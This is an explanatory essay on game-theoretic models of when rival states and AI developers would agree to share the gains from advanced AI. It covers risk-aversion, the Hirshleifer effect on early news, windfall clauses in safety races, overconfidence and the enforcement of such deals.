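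Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409. News due next month is equally likely to raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus would be 6,016 at 90% and 9,353 at 70%. The average is 7,685, which is 724 less than today's surplus.

The favourite, here the United States, may still want to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus equally, signing today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait for the news, the United States will get either 6,989 or 5,308. It values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,091, so it has a reason to hold out. China will get either 3,011 or 4,692, which it values as much as a guaranteed 3,759, so it wants to sign now.

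China can solve this by offering better terms. It has to give up about 300 units more than an equal division of the surplus would require, and it could give up about 450 more before waiting became the better choice. Both sides do better by signing today for 6,150 and 3,850 than by waiting. Moorhouse concludes that because such a side payment is always possible, both sides should prefer to sign early even when one is already well ahead.

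The range of payments that both sides would accept is narrower than the shrinking surplus suggests. The average surplus falls by 724 units, but only about 150 units separate the least that the United States would accept today from the most that China would pay. A deal signed next month would still divide the same 10,000 units, so the two sides would lose only protection against a swing in the terms by waiting.

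The favourite's reason to hold out also depends on the shape of its utility function. With square-root utility, dividing the surplus equally gives each side a share nearly equal to its chance of winning. A side with an 80% chance gets about 80%, and its share after the news will still average about 80%. Waiting only makes that share less certain, so both sides want to sign immediately and no side payment is needed.

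Real negotiators might not agree on terms so readily. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) pointed out that states must settle on one of many possible agreements before they can enforce any of them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because a cheat has more future cooperation to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will have to accept those terms for longer. A division of all future resources would last longer than almost any treaty in history. In Moorhouse's model, two sides with even odds could argue over every split from 1/99 to 99/1.

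A deadline can make this worse. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), a review of research on overconfident negotiators, describes how they may delay settling until the last minute. Missing the deadline would be so damaging that whoever has the stronger bargaining position just before it can demand a large share, and each side expects to be in that position. In these models the parties can lose about half of what they were bargaining over. They know when the deadline is, but the United States and China would not know when one of them was about to pull far ahead, so a plan to sign at the last minute could easily fail.

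### What partial news costs

As with the two firms, the fall in the surplus overstates the harm from early news. That harm is better judged from each rival's position before the news arrives. Suppose the rivals start at even odds and do not sign an agreement. A public signal then makes one of them the favourite, and they divide the remaining surplus equally. The last two columns of the table show the guaranteed amount that each rival would have valued, before the signal, as much as facing this uncertain outcome. Signing an even split in advance would give each of them 5,000.

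| Favourite's chance after the signal | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Value of waiting, logarithmic utility | Value of waiting, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 8,409 | 3,135 | 4,937 | 4,500 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 1,763 | 4,587 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 3,688 | 930 | 3,880 | 3,590 |
| 99% | 879 | 193 | 2,052 | 2,999 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,550 |

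With logarithmic utility, a signal that makes one side a 90% favourite reduces the surplus by 39%, but each side loses only about 8% of what an early deal would have given it. If the signal identifies the winner, each side loses 98%. Nearly all the harm therefore comes after one side has become the overwhelming favourite. With square-root utility, the loss is 20% at 90% odds and 49% at certainty, so it is larger than under logarithmic utility at first but smaller by the end.

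So here too, rivals who know roughly who is ahead can still get most of the benefit of an agreement, but only if they sign before the favourite's chance of winning rises from 90% to 99%.

Whether the rivals have time to sign depends on how gradually the news arrives. If a lead grows in stages, the favourite's chance of winning will pass through 80% and 90%, and the rivals can negotiate at each stage. A sudden jump from 60% to 99% would leave them no time to negotiate. Moorhouse warns that a state might find it fairly easy to build up in secret the technologies it needs to break away. If so, its rival might learn of the lead only once it was decisive.

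News can also do harm without revealing who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. If both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, the frontrunner becomes self-confident, the laggard desperate, and they race. Moderate uncertainty about the technology makes a pause rational under more conditions, because neither can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. A deal to share the gains would reduce that advantage, so signing one early might make a later pause more likely.

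### How risk-averse the rivals are

If the rivals are risk-neutral, there is no surplus at any odds, as was true for the two firms. At even odds, the surplus is 9,800 with logarithmic utility and 4,900 with square-root utility, so its size depends heavily on how risk-averse the rivals are.

In the logarithmic version, the United States at even odds would accept 1% of future resources and leave China with 99% rather than take its chances. With an 80% chance of winning, it would still accept as little as 16%. It's difficult to imagine a government signing either deal. Part of the problem is that the model counts only what each side owns, but a state with 1% of the world's resources might not be able to defend them against a rival with 99%.

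The large surplus also requires the loser to lose almost everything. Moorhouse gives a smaller example in which one party will have 100 units and the other 25, with equal chances and square-root utility. Each has an expected utility of 7.5 without a deal and 7.91 if they pool their resources and take 62.5 units each. A guaranteed 56.25 units would also give a utility of 7.5, so the combined surplus from the deal is 12.5 units out of 125, or 10%. With logarithmic utility, the surplus would still be only 20%, and the favourite would refuse an even split if its chance of winning exceeded 66%. If the losing AI company would still have a profitable business, its position is closer to this example than to the one with 10,000 units.

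Shareholders who also own stock in a rival company have little need for insurance, but Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles to spreading risk this way. Investors may be unable to buy into private companies, a firm may be committed to a single industry, and technology may change too quickly for anyone to rebalance a portfolio in time. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in one company have even more reason to want insurance. But Bostrom and colleagues expect some people to make big bets deliberately, and such people are probably more common among founders of AI companies than elsewhere.

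States have more reason to be risk-averse. Forethought argues that people become more averse to losing a large fraction of their wealth as they get richer. If superintelligence creates enormous abundance, a guaranteed 80% of the total should be much more attractive than an 80% chance of all of it.

That argument works best for goals that a limited amount of money can satisfy, such as comfort and safety. But Moorhouse notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources almost in proportion to their amount, since twice the resources might do twice the good. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible would value resources in a similar way. So insurance may appeal least to leaders with the greatest ambitions for the long-term future.

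A deal is possible even if only one side is risk-averse. If the United States were risk-neutral and China had logarithmic utility, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900. The deal would insure China, and the United States would want a little over half of the total in return. At 90% odds, the least the United States would accept would rise to about 9,000, and the surplus would drop to 997. When the United States is risk-neutral, each piece of news in its favour immediately raises the smallest share it will accept.

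Rivals who don't mind risk can still have a reason to cooperate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize while their speed adds to a danger they all face. Sharing the prize wouldn't raise their combined payoff, which includes the prize whoever wins it. They gain from coordinating because each laboratory bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. That gain doesn't come from insurance, so learning who is ahead wouldn't automatically remove it.

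### When each side expects to win

The American and Chinese governments might not agree on p. For the two firms with square-root utility, a deal became impossible when each believed it had an 80% chance of winning. In Moorhouse's logarithmic model, the same beliefs give each side a floor of 1,585 and still leave a surplus of 6,830. If each side puts its chance at 90%, the surplus is 2,038 units. A deal becomes impossible only when both are more than about 92% confident. With square-root utility the limit is about 70%, and if both sides are risk-neutral, any overconfidence rules out a deal.

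Overconfidence is harder to accommodate when there are more rivals. Three states that were each 90% sure of winning would together demand at least 11,943 units, which is more than the total. Several companies in more than one country are competing to build advanced AI, so the two-party calculation probably understates the difficulty.

The most detailed evidence about overconfident negotiators in Yildiz's review comes from medical malpractice cases. Yasutora Watanabe fitted a bargaining model to cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. He estimated that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 95.7% chance of winning on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 29.8%, and that the true figure was 49.8%. Defendants therefore gave themselves a 70.2% chance, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to about 166%.

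Two states as overconfident as these litigants could still reach a deal in the logarithmic model. Their floors would be about 6,705 and 642, leaving a surplus of roughly 2,650. With square-root utility, their floors would add up to more than 14,000, so no deal would be possible. Florida litigants may not be a good guide to the overconfidence of governments, which have intelligence agencies but also have reasons to convince themselves they are winning.

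The rules of the contest also affect whether overconfident parties settle. Yildiz describes work by James Andreoni and Ray Madoff comparing courts where the judge must award either full damages or nothing with courts where the judge can set damages in proportion to the strength of the case. Overconfident parties are less likely to settle in the all-or-nothing courts, because a modest disagreement about the evidence can become a large disagreement about who will get everything. A race for a decisive strategic advantage has the same all-or-nothing structure. Anything that left the loser with more would reduce the effect of overconfidence, although it would also leave less risk to insure.

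Disagreement also undermines the argument that delay is harmful on average. That argument requires p to be a martingale, so both sides must hold the same beliefs. An overconfident side expects future news to prove it right, and therefore expects its rival to accept worse terms later. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade*, proved that two such parties may both wait, even though each knows that delay does harm. They settle only once they are learning too slowly for more waiting to be worthwhile. Optimism alone does not cause the delay in this model, because optimistic parties who expect to learn slowly enough agree immediately.

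Rivals that agree about their odds of winning should sign before more news comes out, but those that are each convinced they will win may insist on waiting. AI developers publish new models and test results often, so each can plausibly hope that the next release will persuade its rivals. In one version of the bargaining model, waiting like this can shrink what the parties have to divide by 17%.

### How early deals would divide power

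Moorhouse also argues that people outside the negotiations should want an early deal. If one state took everything, a single autocrat could impose narrow values on the whole future, and nobody could leave. With two surviving systems, people could compare them, and the systems could compete and trade. Anyone unsure which values are right has a reason not to stake the future on one set.

The timing of a deal affects its terms. If the two sides divide the surplus from the deal equally, each gets half the total when they sign at even odds. At 90% odds the favourite gets 70% of the total, and at 99% it gets 96%. Since both sides have the same concave utility function, an even split maximises their combined utility. Moorhouse compares this to Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. The more evenly the parties share their ignorance, the closer their agreement should be to what is best for them overall. As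 they learn their positions, the terms depend more on what each could get without a deal. He calls the analogy imperfect because real rivals are only partly ignorant of their positions.

"Overall" here refers only to the two parties to the deal. An even split between Washington and Beijing could leave other countries with nothing, unless one of the two chose to share further. It would also guarantee a permanent share to whichever government treated its own people worse. Moorhouse accepts that people might regret early deals for other reasons too, and proposes safeguards.

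Some readers questioned whether dividing the future between two powers was a good aim. finm (2026) posted a summary of Moorhouse's paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, on a discussion forum. A commenter called OscarD worried that two lasting powers might threaten each other, go to war or waste resources competing in space. OscarD suggested that the United States and China instead build one superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its decisions. They could agree on a process of moral reflection for it to follow. Each side presumably thinks its own values are correct, so each would expect the process to favour them. Overconfidence would therefore make this deal easier, although it makes dividing resources harder. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build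 superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

A more detailed proposal would spread power by letting trailing developers catch up. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarise "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, publish their research and allow companies in several countries to reach similar capability. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The scenario's creators give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

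Under Plan A, the leading country makes the larger concession, because its rival gets access to its research and time to catch up. In Moorhouse's model, the trailing country instead makes the side payment to the leader. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China are also most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Shared fear of a catastrophe would not settle this dispute over relative power.

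Moorhouse's model gives some idea of when Washington would agree. Suppose the American government thought it had an 80% chance of winning and treated parity with China as an even split of future resources. With logarithmic utility, it would accept parity, because the smallest share it would take is 1,585 units, which is less than half the total. With square-root utility, that minimum would be 6,432 units, which is more than half, so it would refuse unless China offered something else or the deal also made a catastrophe less likely.

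## The case that a known leader may still agree

In Moorhouse's model, the prize is 10,000 units no matter who wins or how. If a reckless race could destroy the prize, a leader would have a reason to share even if everyone knew who would win. Rivals with a share of the gains have less reason to race hard, which makes the leader's victory safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled this formally in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that firms are often more willing to sign a windfall clause after they learn one another's capabilities than before, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues expected willingness to fall as a firm's prospects became clear.

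### A race in which caution costs speed

The model of the race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

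A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can afford to be. Let D be the leader's margin, the difference between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. The follower would then win, with a payoff of about s − D. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − e)s. So the follower holds back as long as

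(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or equivalently **s ≤ D/e**

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking. That level is D/e, or 1 if D is at least as large as e.

Suppose e is 0.5 and D is 0.25. The leader is sure to win the race, but its safety is 0.5, so it has an even chance of causing a catastrophe when it wins. Its payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.25. The leader would like to be more careful, but the follower would then cut its own precautions and overtake it.

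Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous, which they call "the curse of too much information". In their model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks when it sees a strong rival close behind.

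This curse is a different harm from the Hirshleifer effect, because the news would change how carefully the teams build their AI even if they had never considered insuring each other. The news also gives them a new reason to make a deal.

### Adding a windfall clause to the race

Bova and colleagues simplify the windfall clause by replacing the original proposal's rising rates with a fixed share of the prize that the winner gives to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it. Donation enmity applies the enmity scale to how firms value donated money. A firm with a donation enmity of 0.4 values a donated dollar as much as 60 cents of its own, whichever firm donates it.

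In the example with e = 0.5 and D = 0.25, suppose donation enmity is 0.4 and both firms pledge 62.5% of the prize. If the AI works, the winner keeps 0.375 and values its donation at another 0.375, for a total of 0.75. The loser values what the winner keeps at half of 0.375, or about 0.19, and the donation at 0.375, for a total of about 0.56. Winning safely is therefore worth only a third more than losing to a safe rival, whereas it was worth twice as much without the clause.

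The leader can therefore take full precautions. To overtake a leader with a safety of 1, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.75. Its payoff would then be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, the same as it gets by holding back. The pledge raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1, the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and the follower's from 0.25 to 0.56. The leader gains from the pledge even though it gives away most of the prize and both firms knew from the start who would win.

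The leader does best with the smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe. If it pledges only 50%, its safety rises only to 0.8 and its payoff to 0.64. A larger pledge than necessary gives more away without making the race any safer, and if the leader pledges everything, its payoff is 0.60. The follower would prefer a pledge of 100%, so the firms still have something to negotiate.

The size of the leader's best pledge depends on its margin. The table keeps enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.4.

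| Leader's margin (D) | Leader's safety without a clause | Pledge the leader prefers | Leader's payoff, without and with the clause | Follower's payoff, without and with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 94% | 0.10 / 0.63 | 0.05 / 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.15 / 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 29% | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.53 |
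| 0.50 or more | 1 | None | 1 / no clause | 0.50 / no clause |

A leader that is barely ahead will give away almost everything, because otherwise it would have only a 10% chance of surviving if it won. As its margin grows, the danger shrinks and it pledges less. Once D reaches e, the leader is safe without a clause. A 62.5% pledge would then only cut its payoff from 1 to 0.75, so it declines.

### Early and late clauses

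Bova and colleagues distinguish an early clause, which firms choose before they know one another's capabilities, from a late clause, which they choose afterwards. For each, they calculate the highest donation enmity at which firms would still sign a clause strong enough to make the race fully safe.

For a late clause, the limit is 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. If s is 0.5, the limit is about 0.67. Safety is never above 1, so the limit is never below 0.5, and an endangered leader can always find an acceptable clause if its donation enmity is 0.5 or less.

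When donation enmity is above 0.5, a leader may want a large pledge or none. If it is 0.6 in the example, any pledge below about 56% leaves the leader worse off than no clause, because the leader gives up money and gains too little safety. A pledge of 71% raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.57. Both firms would sign, even though each would rather its rival keep the prize than have the money donated, since enmity between the firms is 0.5.

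For an early clause, the limit is 1 minus the payoff a firm expects without any clause. At the paper's standard parameters (two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5), the limit is about 0.4. The early limit is lower partly because the firms must choose one pledge before they know how close the race will be. Only a pledge of 100% guarantees full safety in every case, and that is usually more than they turn out to need.

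Bova and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this that firms will rarely want to back out of an early clause when they learn who is ahead. That conclusion depends on how they treat leaders that are already safe. At the standard parameters, the leader's margin is at least as large as enmity about 56% of the time, and a leader in that position would refuse any clause. When Bova and colleagues average the late limits, they give these leaders a limit of 0.5, which is what the formula produces when s is 1, and the average is about 0.59. Counting these leaders as zero instead lowers the average to about 0.31, below the limit for an early clause.

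The refusals do not reduce safety, since a leader that declines for this reason would have been careful anyway. But they matter a great deal to anyone who wants the gains from AI to be shared, because the leader that refuses to sign is the one with the largest lead, whose prize is most likely to materialise.

Early clauses also do better in the most dangerous races, where enmity is high or many firms compete. With five firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the early limit is about 0.93 and the average late limit about 0.78, even with the paper's generous treatment of safe leaders. Before capabilities are public, each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects a disaster about two times in three, whoever wins, so it will accept almost anything in exchange for a safe race. A firm that knows it is the leader has much more to lose by signing.

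An endangered leader that signed early would still prefer its clause to none, but would want to weaken the clause. In the two-firm example, cutting the pledge from 100% to 62.5% would raise the leader's payoff from 0.60 to 0.75. Bova and colleagues leave renegotiation out of the model and suggest it for future work. They also assume that the winner will honor its pledge. During the race, the pledge protects the leader by keeping the follower from overtaking. Once the AI has been built and works, the winner no longer needs that protection and could raise its payoff to 1 by keeping everything.

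### Insurance against losing and protection from disaster

The result is compatible with the Hirshleifer effect because the leader in this model doesn't agree to the deal to insure itself against losing. When capabilities are public, the leader is certain to win, so the surplus formulas from the earlier examples give zero and the deal has no value as insurance by the time the firms sign it.

Payoffs in the model are also linear in the prize, so the firms are risk-neutral about money and would gain nothing from mutual insurance even if nobody knew who was ahead. In return for its pledge, the leader gets a better chance that there will be a prize at all.

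If the leader pledged 62.5% and its safety stayed at 0.5, its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. The increase in safety then doubles the payoff to 0.75. So the leader loses 0.125 by donating and gains 0.375 from the lower risk of disaster. The two farmers could not gain this way, because no agreement between them could affect the river.

Nor could mutual insurance protect the rivals from this danger, since a disaster that ruins both leaves neither with anything to pay.

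In this model, learning capabilities before signing can benefit the firms. At the standard parameters with a donation enmity of 0.4, a firm that doesn't yet know its capability expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause and 0.60 with the best clause signed at that stage. If the firms wait until capabilities are public and the leader then chooses its preferred clause or none, each can expect about 0.71. Waiting lets them fit the pledge to the danger and skip it when there is no danger. This gain from better decisions is the Blackwell effect. The firms could do at least as well by signing early if the contract made the pledge depend on how close the race turned out to be.

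But ignorance can still help risk-neutral firms to agree. Suppose donation enmity is only 0.2, and the firms know that one of them will lead by at least e but not which. Without a clause, the winner will get 1 and the loser 0.5, an average of 0.75. If they pledge the whole prize, both will get 0.8, so both sign. A firm that knows it is the leader would lose 0.2 by signing, so it refuses. Learning early who leads therefore prevents a deal worth making, because both firms benefit from the donation but only the winner gives up the prize. This is a case of Bostrom's unveiling hazard.

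A known leader may therefore agree to share if its rivals can make the race dangerous for it and sharing makes them less inclined to do so. The first condition holds when the lead is known to be narrow, but not when it is known to be commanding.

### How much firms would have to value the donations

In the earlier example with no risk of disaster, a firm sure of winning would sign a windfall clause only if it valued a donated dollar at a full dollar. A 50% risk of disaster lowers that threshold to about 33 cents. This is a large drop, but many investors may still value a donated dollar at less.

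The limit of 1/(1 + s) also shows how dangerous a race must be before a leader will sign. A firm that values a donated dollar at 20 cents has a donation enmity of 0.8. It will sign a late clause only if its safety without one is 0.25 or less, which means at least a 75% risk of disaster. At 10 cents, the risk would have to be at least about 89%. So the model predicts that a leader will sign only if it cares a good deal about where the money goes or believes that the race is extremely dangerous.

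A direct payment to the follower would be cheaper for the leader than a donation. If each firm values money in its rival's hands at half its own, as an enmity of 0.5 implies, the leader in the example could make the race fully safe by promising the follower about 29% of the prize. The leader's payoff would be 0.86 and the follower's 0.64, both higher than under the donation clause, though the public would get less. Each dollar paid to the follower makes losing more attractive and winning less attractive, whereas a donation is worth the same to both firms.

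### When the leader might not win

In Armstrong's model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same basic race between two states. The odds depend on the gap in performance multiplied by a number they call decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.25 higher wins about 82% of the time if decisiveness is 6, and about 62% of the time if it is 2.

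Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three levels of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues. The race is always at least as safe when no state knows any capability as when each knows only its own. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes 6.

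Public knowledge has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both see little chance that the laggard will catch up, but states that discover they are close cut corners. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners helps less, so close rivals quickly become more careful and the first effect dominates.

Luck also leaves some room for mutual insurance after capabilities are public. A state with a 62% chance of winning still can't be sure it will win, so insurance keeps most of its value. A leader in a less decisive race can therefore have reason to make a deal both because it might lose and because it might cause a disaster by winning.

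The paper illustrates its argument with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev said its factories were producing them like sausages. The United States had no reliable count, feared it was far behind, and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a regional race. Most states that are openly far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the peaceful technology that comes with it.

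These cases fit the model's predictions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations. The treaty is the most relevant to a known leader because the states' positions were already public when they bargained. The leaders offered technology in return for restraint, and they had reason to, since a laggard with a bomb would still have been dangerous.

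In Armstrong's model, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, so a leader with a wide margin has nothing to fear from anyone else's carelessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both sides ran risky tests along the way. These races are more dangerous because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, states that don't know their capabilities may choose up to 45% less safety than when only the winner's count. A leader in such a race couldn't make itself safe just by being careful, so it might pay even a distant follower to be careful too. That makes it less likely to refuse an agreement outright than Bova's model implies.

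### Slowing down without a deal

A leader that wants a safer race could also slow down and hope that its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

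In the same model, a firm may benefit from credibly committing to move more cautiously. Its competitors should then slow down as well, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every participant better off. As in Bova's model, the gain comes from a lower risk of disaster, so firms can benefit even if they know who is ahead. But the firm commits only to slowing down, so its rivals have no claim on its profits if it still wins.

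How far the rivals would slow down is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers three equally matched laboratories that use half their computing power for capability research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. When one laboratory slows down by a small amount, its rivals may even speed up, depending on how large the winner's prize is compared with what every laboratory keeps.

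Making the prize smaller has a much larger effect in this model. If the winner's prize drops from 50% to 25% of the industry's value, the laboratories cut their research to about 8% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. That supports the mechanism behind Bova's result, in which sharing makes the race safer because there is less to win. The figures are illustrative, and they are little guide to how a clear leader would behave because the laboratories in the model start out level.

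*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does have a clear leader, and it models an indefinite race instead of a single round. Two firms can each see the other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances separately at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader may stop and wait until the follower has caught up, after which both advance no faster than safety research. The leader gives up its entire advantage without a contract, even though there is no doubt about who is ahead, because its profits would otherwise be exposed to a growing danger. A leader that has gone well past the safe level keeps racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up, and during a long pause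 the leader would forgo growth and remain exposed to the risk from what it has already built.

At intermediate levels of risk, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader with a small advantage is exactly at the safe level. If the follower will slow down after catching up, the leader is better off waiting. If the follower will race regardless, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races. Both outcomes are stable, but both firms would prefer the one in which they slow down together. An agreement could help a known leader here just by settling which outcome to expect.

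More information, at least about what the firms are doing now, makes that kind of restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm keep its newest system hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival could react. Restraint holds at high risk however long the delay is, holds at moderate risk only if the delay is short enough, and fails at low risk even with a very short delay.

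## The case that enforcement matters more than timing

The firms in Bova's model always pay what they pledged, and so do the two states in Moorhouse's, but a real winner would be tempted not to. If no agreement can bind the winner, it matters little whether the rivals sign before or after they know who is ahead.

### Failing to sign and failing to perform

Suppose the two farmers sign their agreement in March and the flood forecast arrives in April. The southern farmer has already promised half the harvest. If the promise holds, the forecast does no harm, as Green's theorem implies. If nothing enforces it, the southern farmer can keep everything and leave the northern farmer with nothing, just as if the forecast had come first.

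If rival developers learn who will win before they sign a benefit-sharing agreement, the winner no longer has a reason to sign. Only this loss of a possible agreement is the Hirshleifer effect in the strict sense. Signing sooner prevents it, but the winner will still eventually learn that it has won and be tempted to break the agreement.

The participation constraint requires each party to gain at least as much by keeping an agreement as by leaving it. In the two-firm example, a firm that wins 100 and owes 50 will pay only if it would lose at least 50 by refusing. That loss could come from a court judgment, retaliation, or customers, staff and future partners going elsewhere.

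The temptation to leave grows as the race goes on. A firm that has signed an even split wants to leave only once its chance of winning passes about 71%. At 80%, its gamble is worth 64, so a penalty of 14 for leaving is enough to keep it in. The penalty must rise to 31 at 90% and to 50 once the firm has won. Bova and colleagues claim that firms will rarely want to leave an early clause, but that applies only before the race is won.

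If a firm would lose less than 50 by breaking an agreement, the firms can still rely on one with a smaller payment. A winner that would lose 20 by cheating will pay up to 20. The table shows what this partial insurance is worth to each firm at even odds.

| Cost of breaking the agreement | Largest reliable split | Guaranteed amount each firm values equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 99 / 1 | 30 |
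| 10 | 90 / 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 / 20 | 45 |
| 50 or more | 50 / 50 | 50 |

Even weak enforcement helps a lot, because the first few units matter most to a loser who has nothing else. The 80/20 split is also what the firms would reach if they waited for an 80% signal and then divided the surplus equally. Limiting what a firm loses by cheating to 20 therefore does as much harm as waiting for that signal before signing. If a firm loses nothing by cheating, an agreement is worthless whenever it is signed, and there is no insurance for early news to destroy.

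Signing late can also make enforcement harder. If a signal gives one firm an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, the firms might then agree to a guaranteed 80/20 split. The favourite would owe only 20 if it won, but the other firm would owe 80 if it won. Under an even split signed before the signal, either winner would owe 50.

### Sharing risk when anyone can leave

In *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017) model many small countries whose incomes rise and fall independently. The countries can agree to insure one another against every possible outcome, but any country can leave after it sees its income for the year and must then live on its own income forever. In an earlier version, *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (2015), Denderski and Stoltenberg attribute this weak enforcement to the lack of a higher authority that could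 make countries pay.

What keeps a rich country paying is the insurance it would lose. Suppose the two firms compete for a new prize of 100 every year, always at even odds. If they share each prize equally, both get a utility of 7.07 every year. A winner that refuses to share gets 10 this year and an average of 5 in later years. If β is the weight it gives to the future and 1 − β the weight it gives to this year, it will share as long as

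10(1 − β) + 5β ≤ 7.07, or equivalently **β ≥ 0.59**

Firms that place at least 59% of the weight on the future can share without a court to enforce the agreement. A firm that expects this year's prize to be the last has no future cooperation to lose, so it keeps everything. A decisive strategic advantage would be a last prize of this kind.

The countries in the model also get two signals about next year's income. Everyone sees the public signal, but only the country concerned sees the private one. Each signal's accuracy is between 50% (worthless) and 100%. If only one signal is informative, making it more accurate reduces welfare, as Hirshleifer's argument suggests. But Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that if private signals are accurate enough, more accurate public signals improve risk sharing. Their proof applies when rich countries are on the verge of leaving and some insurance is possible.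 The journal version, *Risk sharing with private and public information* (2020), reports the same result.

Rich countries with good private news are the hardest to keep in the agreement. In the simplest version of the model, the terms can't depend on private news, because countries would misreport it to get a better deal. The agreement must therefore offer every rich country enough to satisfy those with good private news. With a public signal, the terms can differ between countries.

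Suppose a country's private signal is 90% accurate and predicts a high income next year. A public signal that is 70% accurate raises the probability of a high income from 90% to only about 95% if it agrees with the private signal, but lowers the probability to about 79% if it disagrees. Rich countries with bad public news become much more willing to pay for insurance, while those with good public news become only slightly less willing. The agreement can therefore collect more from rich countries overall and pass it on to poor countries.

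If private signals are uninformative, the same public signal moves the probability from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The two changes are equal, but the agreement must give up more to keep the countries with good news than it gains from the others, because countries with good news already consume more and value each extra unit less. In one of Denderski and Stoltenberg's illustrations, the harm and benefit of public information cancel out when private signals are about 70% accurate.

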